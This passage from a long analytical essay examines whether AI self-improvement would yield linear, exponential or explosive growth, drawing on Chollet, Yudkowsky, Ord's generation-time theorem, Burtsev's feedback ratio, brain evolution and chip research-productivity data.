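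Chollet got a different result because he assumed the exponential decrease that the simulation did not show. In his model, an AI makes discoveries about intelligence and rewrites its own code to use them. For the same effort, each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor, and the AI's speed is proportional to the total value of its discoveries so far.

In an invented example, the first discovery is worth 8 units and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. The total approaches 16, so the AI's speed levels off too. The AI, which Chollet compares to "a frustrated grad student", then makes discoveries at a steady pace, but its rate of progress falls towards zero because each discovery is worth less than the last.

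This conclusion is very close to its premise. If the total value of all possible discoveries is finite, progress has to run out eventually, however clever the researcher. Chollet more or less accepts this when he calls the result intuitive for anyone who admits that "there is only so much that one can discover about intelligence". He also says that progress could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. The model therefore allows an explosion that carries AI far beyond human ability before it stops.

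Chollet also treats the claim that each equal advance takes exponentially more effort as "strictly equivalent" to the claim that each equal effort yields an exponentially smaller advance. The claims differ because only the second implies a ceiling. The table compares both with the square-root pattern, starting each at 800 points.

| Assumption | Impact of four equal blocks of effort | Self-improving AI on fixed hardware |
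|---|---|---|
| Total impact grows as the square root of effort | 800, 331, 254, 214 | Progress is linear |
| Every further 800 points takes twice the effort of the last | 800, 468, 332, 258 | Progress keeps slowing, with no ceiling |
| Each block yields half as much as the last | 800, 400, 200, 100 | Progress stalls below 1,600 points |

Chollet's simulated figures of 801, 310 and 246 are closest to the top row. His claim that exponentially growing resources produce linear progress holds in the middle row. If every advance takes twice the effort of the last, a field whose research effort doubles every decade makes one advance per decade. With square-root returns, the same field's progress would grow exponentially, doubling every two decades. If there were a ceiling of 1,600 points, no amount of resources would get the field past it.

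If science has been turning exponentially growing resources into linear progress, it resembles the middle row. A self-improving AI with fixed resources would then become very slow to improve, because this is essentially the case in which the twentieth step took about 26,000 years.

### Whether science is linear, and whether new fields refill the pool

Chollet's original evidence for linear progress was mostly his own impression of several fields. He later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied data. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, an interview clip, he says they asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past century or so. If science were speeding up, significant discoveries should have become more frequent or more important, but the graph was flat in every discipline.

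This is better evidence than counts of papers and patents, which Chollet rightly says mostly measure how many people are doing research. But it measures progress by how important experts think the discoveries are, which may not match what the discoveries allow people to do. The linear gains in chess ratings are ambiguous in the same way, and Princeton CITP notes that they came from exponentially growing inputs.

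Unlike the simulation, real science also keeps opening new fields, which can change the result completely. Chollet's example is the transistor, which created the new subject of what to do with transistors. With square-root returns and 801 points for the first researcher, sixteen researchers working in one field would collect about 3,200 points, but they would collect about 6,400 if a new field of the same kind opened after every fourth researcher. Progress per researcher would also stop declining over the long run, because every group of four would contribute the same total of about 1,600 points. A fixed research community would then make steady progress, and an AI that kept getting better at research would progress faster and faster.

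Chollet anticipated this objection and replied that new paradigms also come from a finite pool and get exponentially harder to find, so an exponentially growing research community finds them only at a linear rate. But he has no data about paradigms, and he had none about discoveries either, which is why he chose random numbers for them. His reply extends the original assumption from discoveries to paradigms, where it is even harder to check. Historical evidence is needed to establish how often new fields open and how rich they are, and the simulation doesn't provide it.

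### From finite pools to friction

Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* made a broader argument, focusing less on the supply of discoveries and more on everything else a researcher depends on. Chollet described intelligence as only one part of a system that also includes tools, other people and the surrounding culture, and argued that if one part improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. He pointed out that civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for a long time, and said that it does so "at a roughly linear pace". He expected AI to join this process without changing its character.

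Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had claimed that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period, and Yudkowsky answered that "a single glance at world GDP" refutes this. World GDP does refute a claim that general, but it is weaker evidence about whether a given amount of research yields as much as it used to, because a rising population and a great deal of investment helped the world economy grow.

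Yudkowsky broadly agreed that scientific progress had been roughly linear in recent times, but blamed human institutions. He added that every new human has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas one AI could copy its knowledge to another. His main example of what AI might therefore achieve is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. This shows that a machine need not take the centuries that humans took to build up their knowledge. But Go has fixed rules and a computer can tell at once who has won, while testing whether a new AI design is better may take a long and expensive experiment.

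The two disagree less about bottlenecks than it may seem. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, and guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster. This would mean that research power grows roughly as the 0.57th power of thinking speed. If only thinking speed improved, and difficulty rose in proportion to it, p would be about −0.4 and progress would slow. Yudkowsky expects an explosion because he thinks AI would improve in many other ways too, and he doesn't think difficulty rises that fast.

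In the interview, Chollet called this kind of resistance "exponential friction". As a field grows, its researchers spend more time learning what is already known and keeping up with one another, and they need costlier equipment because earlier researchers have already done the cheap experiments. AI could avoid part of this, because a copied system does not need years of education. But large groups of AI researchers would still have to coordinate, and copying would not make experiments cheaper.

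Chollet also suggested that progress might stay linear because scientists and funders expect steady progress and adjust their efforts to maintain it. If investment falls and progress slows, easy discoveries remain available until somebody makes them. This would help explain the suspiciously exact balance between difficulty and effort that linear growth requires. But the explanation depends on people deciding how much research to do, so it gives no reason to expect the balance to last once AI's own improvement supplies most of the research effort. Chollet described his view of self-improving AI as an intuition and said that he was not trying to prove anything.

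His later work is consistent with his earlier view. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argues that simply making models larger has run its course, and expects AI that can adapt to new problems and develop its own solutions. Ndea, the laboratory he co-founded, aims to use such AI to speed up science. Chollet had already said in the interview that recursive self-improvement is real and that any problem-solving process can go faster, but he denied that faster research would set off an explosion.

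Naam was still sceptical in September 2026, when he published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which its introduction calls "a skeptic's take" on recursive self-improvement. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar forecast in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. Lambert expects AI models to become central to developing new models, but expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, because adding computing power and AI agents to a problem brings increasing repetition and waste. Like other bottlenecks, this waste slows growth but does not by itself make it linear.

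## How the time between generations changes the result

Naam's model reached a ceiling because it gave every AI the same fixed time to build its successor. Ord makes that time a variable. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every small gain fed back into research at once. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with research, so capability rises in steps. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them. A smooth curve is a good approximation when the steps are that short, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

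### Growth one generation at a time

Let *I*ₙ be the level of AI after n trips round the loop. Each trip adds a gain, f, that depends on the level already reached:

*I*ₙ₊₁ = *I*ₙ + f(*I*ₙ)

This recurrence counts generations but doesn't give their dates. Ord therefore adds the generation time, Tₙ, which is how long it takes to produce the nth successor. That successor arrives at time T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ.

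A better AI researcher can finish the same upgrade sooner or make a bigger upgrade in the same time. Both raise the rate of progress, so the growth equation does not distinguish between them. Ord shows that only shorter generations can make capability infinite by a finite date.

Suppose that every generation takes a year and that the level squares each time, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This is far faster than exponential growth, because the average doubling time keeps shrinking, from a year in the first generation to six months, three months and then six weeks. Yet capability is finite on every date, because only a finite number of upgrades have happened by then and each was finite. So the doubling time can shrink towards zero without the curve ever becoming vertical.

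By Ord's theorem, capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. The requirement on time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, lets infinitely many generations fit in before some date. The requirement on gains, the boundlessness condition, ensures that those generations pass every finite level.

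Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is no vertical asymptote, however much better each AI is than the last. If they shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, their total is finite, and capability becomes infinite within that time even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

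### The same gain with four different timetables

The theorem matters for linear progress because the same fixed gain per generation can produce a straight line or an explosion, depending on the time between generations. In this table, every generation adds one level and the first takes a year.

| Generation times in years | Years to gain 4 levels | Years to gain 10 levels | Years to gain 100 levels | Growth |
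|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 4 | 10 | 100 | Linear |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 2.08 | 2.93 | 5.19 | Roughly exponential |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, then always 1/8 | 1.875 | 2.625 | 13.875 | Linear after a speed-up |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … | 1.875 | 1.998 | Just under 2 | Infinite at 2 years |

In the third row, the generation time cannot fall below an eighth of a year, or about six and a half weeks. Progress accelerates until the generation time reaches that minimum, then continues at eight levels a year. The line is straight again, but eight times as steep as the original.

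A floor on the time between generations limits how often successors arrive, not how much better each one is, so it does not produce linear growth by itself. Suppose each AI is 50% more capable than the last. Capability then grows by 50% a year with one generation a year and about 26-fold a year with eight, and growth is exponential in both cases. Once generations cannot get any shorter, extra research power can only go into larger gains. The gain stays fixed only if the next level gets harder fast enough to use up all the extra power, so linear growth still requires a balance between difficulty and research power.

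### What could set a floor

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops by which AI might improve AI vary enormously in length. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Improving how developers pretrain a model takes months. Rewriting a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, may take seconds. But rewriting the scaffold doesn't change the model itself, so Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones also make progress.

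Training runs set the most obvious minimum on the time between software generations. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the time needed to train a leading model at about three months, but argued that this could fall. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, developers can train the same model in half the time instead of training a better one. Forethought roughly estimated that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. It takes a sixth doubling to halve the length of training runs to match, so retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it.

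The delay is larger if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simulations, capability becomes infinite after 5 months if there is no retraining, 10 months if the initial training run takes 30 days, and 16 months if it takes 100 days. Capability still becomes infinite because the simulation sets no limit on how fast training can get. Ord, however, expects training times to reach a minimum that further research cannot reduce. Forethought also assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips at once, and warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't.

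The research group Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This is weak evidence about the floor, because companies chose longer runs to use more computing power. Epoch AI also estimated that runs of more than about nine months are a poor choice, since a company that waited could start with better chips and algorithms. Its central estimate of 8.6 months equals one year divided by the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware (ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4). By the same formula, tenfold faster algorithmic progress would cut the longest sensible run to about a month, so today's training times reflect the current pace of progress as well as technical limits.

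The minimum time between generations is harder to reduce when each experiment depends on the result of the last. More computers would let the AI in Hertling's example run trials in parallel, but not trials that can't be designed until the previous one has finished. Chip production is slower still, because new chips need new designs and sometimes new factories. A software loop could continue on existing chips, but all its gains would then have to come from software.

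Companies or governments could also impose a minimum time between generations. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Anthropic committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect was modest because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. By Ord's theorem, such a minimum would rule out a vertical asymptote if it covered every improvement that feeds back into research, but growth could still be very fast.

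A one-off pause, by contrast, lengthens only one generation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in the same essay that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If the generation times would have had a finite total without the pause, they still do with it, and the asymptote comes later.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast growth could be with a fixed delay. In its model, AI does all the research, but an improvement adds to research power only after the delay. The paper proves that any delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite at a finite date. With a three-month delay and returns that would otherwise produce an explosion, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. In practice, that might be hard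 to tell from an explosion. At that rate, capability would rise from 1,000 times its starting level to a million times in about 6.4 months, and to a trillion times in another 6.4 months.

### The phases Ord expects

Ord regards linear growth as one possible result of a floor, but thinks it quite plausible that each generation would instead improve capability by a fixed proportion. An intelligence explosion would then have four phases:

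1. Capability grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generations get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a limit and levels off.

If each generation brings the 50% gain used above, and the time between generations shortens from a year to an eighth of a year, annual growth would rise from 1.5-fold to about 26-fold before levelling off. The final limit might come from the physics of chips, the kind of algorithm in use or a shortage of training data, so it could be well below the highest intelligence possible in principle.

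For progress to be linear instead, the third phase would need to bring equal gains on the chosen scale, rather than equal percentage gains. Ord gives no probability for this. Linear growth could still be fast. If AI research ran ten times as fast as before, growth would still be linear, but people would have to cope with a decade's worth of progress every year.

### When feedback grows and when it dies out

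Ord's theorem takes the size of each gain as given, whereas Burtsev's ratio of feedback to difficulty concerns whether gains build on one another. Burtsev measures capability by the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, and takes the logarithm, so that each halving of cost counts as an equal step. Four quantities then describe the loop:

- **Recursive gain (a)** is the percentage by which research productivity rises for each 1% cut in costs, if nothing gets in the way.
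- **Operational closure (χ)** is the share of that benefit, between 0 and 1, that survives testing and integration and reaches the successor.
- **Frontier hardness (σ)** is the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% cut in costs, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.
- **Delay (τ)** is the time before an improvement comes back as better research.

Feedback grows if the ratio χa/σ is above one. Suppose a is 3, χ is ½ and σ is 2. An improvement that cuts costs by 1% makes research 1.5% more productive through better AI, but 2% less productive because the next problems are harder. The ratio is 0.75, so the improvement's effect fades over successive generations. If better testing raised χ to 0.8, the ratio would be 1.2 and the effect would grow.

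This threshold is different from the one for linear growth. At a ratio of exactly one, speed is constant on Burtsev's logarithmic scale, which means that the amount of work a given budget buys grows exponentially. With σ fixed at 2 and a negligible delay, that amount would grow linearly at a ratio of one half, and as the square of time at 0.75. Feedback can therefore die out in Burtsev's sense while progress is still linear or somewhat faster.

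The delay does not appear in the ratio, so it does not affect whether feedback grows, but it does limit how fast. A small lead can multiply by at most the ratio in each delay period, however many researchers and chips a company adds. With a ratio of 1.06 and a delay of six months, a lead would take at least six years to double, and growth that slow would be very hard to notice in a noisy record. With a ratio of 4, the lead could quadruple every six months.

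Burtsev's simulations use a half-year delay and vary only the recursive gain. They place artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, halfway between today's capability and the limit of the current research approach. Superintelligence is 80% of the way to that limit. Operational closure and frontier hardness both rise as AI improves.

| Recursive gain | Highest ratio reached | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
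|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even a recursive gain of 0.5, which never brings the ratio near one, makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years earlier. At the other extreme, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less than six months. In every run where the ratio rises above one, it later falls back below one as the remaining improvements get harder, unless a new research approach moves the limit. Burtsev took the 24-year baseline from expert surveys, and nobody has directly measured the recursive gain, the rate at which closure rises or the hardness of the frontier. The dates are therefore illustrations, but they show how much the timing depends on the recursive gain.

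Measuring the ratio inside one company might not be enough either, because companies learn from one another. Suppose the ratio within each of two companies is 0.7, and improvements at the other company add 0.5. The combined ratio is 1.2, so feedback can grow even though neither company could sustain that growth alone.

### What a finite record can show

Even perfect measurements could take a long time to reveal acceleration. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and has to decide whether progress is steadily exponential or heading for a vertical asymptote. The observer knows the starting pace and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs about nine of them to keep the chance of error at 5%, and by then less than a tenth of the expected time to the asymptote remains. Smaller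 improvements give more warning. If each adds 1%, about 60% of the time remains. A real observer would know much less, and would also have to consider that growth might be accelerating without ever becoming vertical.

Ord's example of that possibility is an AI whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% and then to 30%. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability is finite on every date, even though the growth equation would suggest a vertical asymptote.

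Ord therefore warns that returns measured over a finite period can neither prove nor rule out an explosion, unless one already knows the form of the growth curve. The theorem depends on the sums of all future gains and generation times, and any record covers only the start. In the table of four timetables, the last two rows are identical for the first four generations, but then one becomes a straight line and the other goes to infinity within another eighth of a year. Weak early returns don't rule out an explosion because later generations could be shorter or bring larger gains. Ord still treats strong measured returns as some evidence for an explosion and weak returns as some evidence against one. He also wants to know whether those returns are rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report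 their generation times.

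## Evidence from brain evolution and computer chips

Following Ord's advice to watch how returns change over time requires a long record, and the record of AI improving AI is short. Brain evolution and chip development provide longer ones. Natural selection turned ape-like brains into human ones over a few million years, and engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s.

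### From ape-like brains to human ones

Natural selection works through random mutation and survival, and it did not become more effective as brains improved. So if each improvement had needed far more work than the last, brain evolution should have slowed down. Yudkowsky argues that it did not, and this is one of his main reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's first premise is that human intelligence did not evolve more and more slowly. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early human relative with an ape-sized brain, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. Steeply rising difficulty would have made the second stretch longer, but it was shorter. He concedes that these fossils are arbitrary markers, so the two stretches may not contain equal amounts of progress. Still, he thinks the wider record of tools,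 campfires, throat shapes and brain size looks linear or slightly accelerating.

The second premise concerns hardware. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, which counts against any theory that each equal step in intelligence multiplies the hardware required. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation made it more efficient, our ancestors could have kept the same abilities with a smaller brain and saved energy. Their brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. As Yudkowsky says, this doesn't show how large the returns to extra thinking were. Those returns may also have fallen recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

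The third premise comes from the mathematics of selection. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s in a population of N has about a 2s chance of spreading to everyone, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes almost 9,000 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought ever smaller advantages, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

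If difficulty was flat, b in the growth equation would be close to zero, and any AI whose research power rose with its capability would make faster and faster progress.

### Why the evolutionary record is hard to read

Selection for intelligence may have become stronger during hominid evolution, because competition depended more on brains as hominids did more with them. Steady progress under growing selection pressure would mean that difficulty was rising, just as growing investment can hide rising difficulty in AI. Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure almost certainly increased. He thinks this explains why brain growth seemed to accelerate, and that the return on a given amount of selection stayed roughly constant. But he has no measurement of how much the pressure increased, so the return could also have fallen.

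Yudkowsky relies on the mathematics of selection to limit how far the intelligence added by each mutation fell. But as he notes, that mathematics sets a minimum for each mutation's benefit to survival and reproduction, not for its benefit to intelligence. If everyone wanted the cleverest available mate, a tiny gain in intelligence could bring many more offspring. Competition for food or status among clever rivals might have a similar effect. Each mutation could then add less and less intelligence but still spread quickly. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such extra benefit from being slightly cleverer.

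The size of the gain is also uncertain. Humans have done things chimpanzees haven't, such as landing on the Moon, but humans also have language, writing and a much larger population. Yudkowsky points out that any part of human achievement credited to these factors can't also be credited to the individual brain. Without a unit of intelligence, nobody can say how many equal steps lie between a chimpanzee and a human.

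Even a correct difficulty curve for evolution may not apply to engineers. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times because the intermediate forms are so hard to reach, whereas engineers can plan a whole wheel in advance. Yudkowsky therefore expects every stage to be easier for engineers than for evolution. But the later stages could still be harder for engineers than the earlier ones. He would be "astonished" if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the level of modern humans. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, so engineers who had reached *Homo erectus* should already have done most of the work.

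This reply is strongest if engineers build something like a brain in the order that evolution did. Language models instead learned from human writing, and could write essays and computer programs without first matching a mouse at getting around a field. The evolutionary record also stops at human level, while much of the dispute is about what happens beyond it. Yudkowsky sees no reason why difficulty should jump just past that point. That is a fair reply to anyone who predicts a sudden barrier, but difficulty could also rise gradually.

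Finally, people can observe only a history in which intelligence evolved. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Almost all the lockpickers fail. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the hundred-hour locks as on the ten-hour ones, so their times don't show how hard each lock was. Likewise, evolution could have included steps that almost no planet gets past, and we couldn't tell from how long those steps took on Earth.

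This objection matters less than the others for the evolution from apes to humans. Extremely unlikely steps should be spread roughly evenly over the billions of years of life's history, so one is unlikely to fall within a particular period of a few million years. The origin of life or of multicellular organisms is a better candidate. A step that was extremely unlikely to evolve could also be easy for an engineer.

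### Intel's constant doubling time

Chips come closer to recursive self-improvement, because better chips help to design the next ones. Naam gives the example of the chipmaker Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run better design software. Yet the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant.

Naam is right that this kind of loop need not explode. But a constant doubling time means the number of transistors grows exponentially, and progress is linear only if each doubling counts as one level. The engineers' brains also stayed the same while their computers improved, so the example doesn't show what would happen if the chips did all the research.

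Yudkowsky once put that question to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart showed Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts, continuing at the same pace even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the problems might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at solving them, which is the constant-time view. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. He asked whether minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds, would still need a year and a half to produce their next generation of computers.

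A match among human engineers is easier to explain. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations for Moore's law. One has to look at the spending to find out how hard the doublings were.

### The research behind Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity across dozens of chip companies and equipment makers. They defined it as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors per chip grew steadily at about 35% a year, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18. The published version (Bloom and colleagues,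 2020) gives the same figure.

If the trend holds steady while effort grows, each step is getting harder. If we count the industry's annual effort in 1971 as one unit, a doubling then took two years and two units of work. By 2014 a doubling still took two years but required 36 units of work, which would have taken an industry of the 1971 size 36 years. If effort grew smoothly, an industry that stayed at its 1971 size would have taken roughly 250 years to make the progress that the real one made in 43.

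But there were about 21 doublings over the period, so each took only about 14% more work than the one before. If AI systems did all the research, and each doubling of transistors let them do 14% more of it a year, the doublings would continue at the same pace without more people or money. If each doubling let them do more than that, the doublings would speed up, at least until they ran into physical limits or had to wait for new factories. Chips, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, are therefore poor evidence that rising difficulty would prevent an explosion.

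The rise in effort weakens one of Yudkowsky's arguments. He argued that if difficulty rose smoothly and steeply enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers could have achieved only slower-than-exponential growth, when in fact their progress was exponential. But a growing workforce can sustain exponential growth even on a steep curve, though the growth would have been much slower than it was. If each doubling of the number of transistors had taken twice as much work as the last, the same increase in effort would have produced a doubling only about once a decade.

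The 14% figure is probably too low as a measure of difficulty. When engineers buy faster computers for the same money, they can do more, but their measured effort doesn't change. The 18-fold rise in effort therefore leaves out the help they got from better tools. If, for illustration, tools made each engineer eight times as productive over the period, the underlying difficulty rose 144-fold, or about 26% per doubling. That is still far below 100%, the rate at which growth would be only exponential if research power rose in proportion to the number of transistors.

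### Chips compared with other fields

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity almost everywhere they looked, but the returns diminished much more gradually for chips than for anything else. They estimate β, the exponent in Jones's growth model for how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy. Each doubling of the technology takes 2^β times as much work as the last, which gives the final column of this table.

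| What improved | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Work for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 1.14 times |
| Sales of US companies, over three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | About 2 times |
| Productivity of the US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold | About 11 times |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 2-fold | 3.8-fold | About 13 times |
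| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | About 23 times |

If research power doubled along with the technology, progress would be linear when each doubling took four times as much work as the last. No row in the table is close to four. Under this assumption, progress in chips would explode, while progress in wheat, corn and the economy would slow down. The assumption is unrealistic, since corn does no research and a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make an AI twice as good a researcher. But the table shows that applying a single rate of rising difficulty from science in general to AI would be misleading, so AI software needs its own estimates.

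Difficulty does not always rise. Research productivity for cotton went up under the broader measure of research, which includes crop protection. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas new ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

Other countries show a similar but uneven pattern. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, reviews a replication that found falling research productivity among companies in Germany and China. A study of Japanese manufacturing found that research productivity rose in some industries and fell in others, with no statistically significant decline overall.

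### Disputes about effort and output

The 18-fold figure depends on whose research counts. Counting only the share of each company's spending that matches its semiconductor patents gives an eightfold rise, and a broader count gives 26-fold. Intel alone gives 347-fold, but that mostly reflects the company's growth from 1971, when it accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending. If duplicated work means that doubling the number of researchers produces only 68% more ideas, the 18-fold rise in effort amounts to about a ninefold rise in useful research. By all these measures, each doubling still got harder.

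Researchers were also working on things other than transistor counts, such as saving energy. What's New Under the Sun replies that this could explain the whole decline only if the share of research aimed at transistor counts had fallen from 100% to about 5%. Some shift is likely, but one that large is hard to believe.

The choice of scale changes the result far more than any of this. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues recalculated the chip result assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors rather than a fixed percentage. Research productivity then rises about 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold. Both calculations are correct, because adding a million transistors became much easier even as doubling the number became harder.

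After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the related complaint that it is odd to be surprised when the next doubling takes more researchers than the first. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

They also measure progress on different scales in different fields, using percentage growth for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine, on the grounds that life expectancy tends to rise linearly. Guzey and colleagues object that crop yields rose linearly too. If a study always uses the scale on which past progress looks steady, any increase in the number of researchers will look like a fall in their productivity.

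What's New Under the Sun defends the use of percentage growth by contrasting researchers with cooks who invent one new recipe a year. The number of recipes grows by 10% a year when there are ten and by 1% when there are a hundred, even though inventing them has become no harder. Researchers, unlike the cooks, get better equipment as the economy grows. Standard growth models predict that this lets a fixed number of researchers sustain a constant percentage rate, but the data contradict this. The argument is relevant to AI because each generation would give the next better equipment. Despite the intense debate, Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about what the data show.

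The newest challenge concerns the link between ideas and growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked patenting by all US companies over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input were rising. Companies that patented more still grew faster, but average growth fell after controlling for patents. Asterisk, covering a 2025 version of the study, reported that the average company's patents per research dollar had risen by about 50% since 1977, although the data vary too much to be sure of any rise. It also reported that breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled.

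Asterisk attributes this to markets, because productive companies no longer take customers from less productive ones as readily as they once did. If so, the figures for the whole economy exaggerate how quickly research gets harder. This obstacle would matter less to an AI company, which can use a better model in its own research without winning any customers. The result for chips is harder to explain this way because it is based on transistor counts, not sales. Patents are also an imperfect measure. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, which indicates influence but not how much the technology improved.

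### Whether every gain takes a doubling

A popular rule of thumb is that each significant gain in capability requires doubling the resources. Chess programs fit this rule well, because each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. Animals also fit it, at least loosely, from worms with hundreds of neurons to insects with many thousands and mammals with billions.

Moore's law fits the rule only if a "significant gain" is very large. The effective number of chip researchers doubled about every ten years, and in that time the number of transistors per chip doubled five times, a 32-fold gain. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues calculate that research effort has to double every 13 years to maintain the same growth. At 1.5% a year, that is a gain of about 21% per doubling of effort. Any field with steady progress and exponentially growing effort will fit the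 rule if a significant gain means whatever happened while effort doubled, so testing the rule requires fixing the size of the gain first.

Human evolution is a difficult case for the rule, because a three- or fourfold increase in brain size came with an enormous gain in ability. One defence is that chimpanzees already had excellent perception, movement and social reasoning but almost no capacity for symbolic thought, so adding that capacity produced a leap. Engineers are unlikely to repeat such a leap, because they work on every promising approach and copy one another's advances. This is close to Yudkowsky's own view that most of the human brain was in place before humans appeared. But if the last step was easy because so much had already been built, it is weak evidence about how hard later steps will be, which also weakens Yudkowsky's case for extrapolating beyond human level.

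Even if the rule held for AI research, progress with fixed outside inputs would be linear only if each gain also doubled the AI's research power. In the fishing example, better tackle did this for the angler, so the waits stayed constant.

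## Whether measured AI progress is linear

Two widely used measures of AI capability show different patterns of growth, mostly because they use different scales. On an index from Epoch AI, the best models improved along a nearly straight line from September 2024 to the summer of 2026. Measured by how long a task would take a human expert, AI ability has been doubling every few months. Both measures cover much the same models and period. The same problem came up years earlier with chess programs.

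### Chess ratings and Felten's argument

In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion, in the Princeton CITP post that also gave the example of the savings account. Felten's graph showed the Elo ratings of chess programs rising in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Exponential growth in a machine's intelligence, *I*, would bring only linear growth in its skill as a designer, so the rate of progress would follow the logarithm of intelligence:

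d*I*/dt = log *I*

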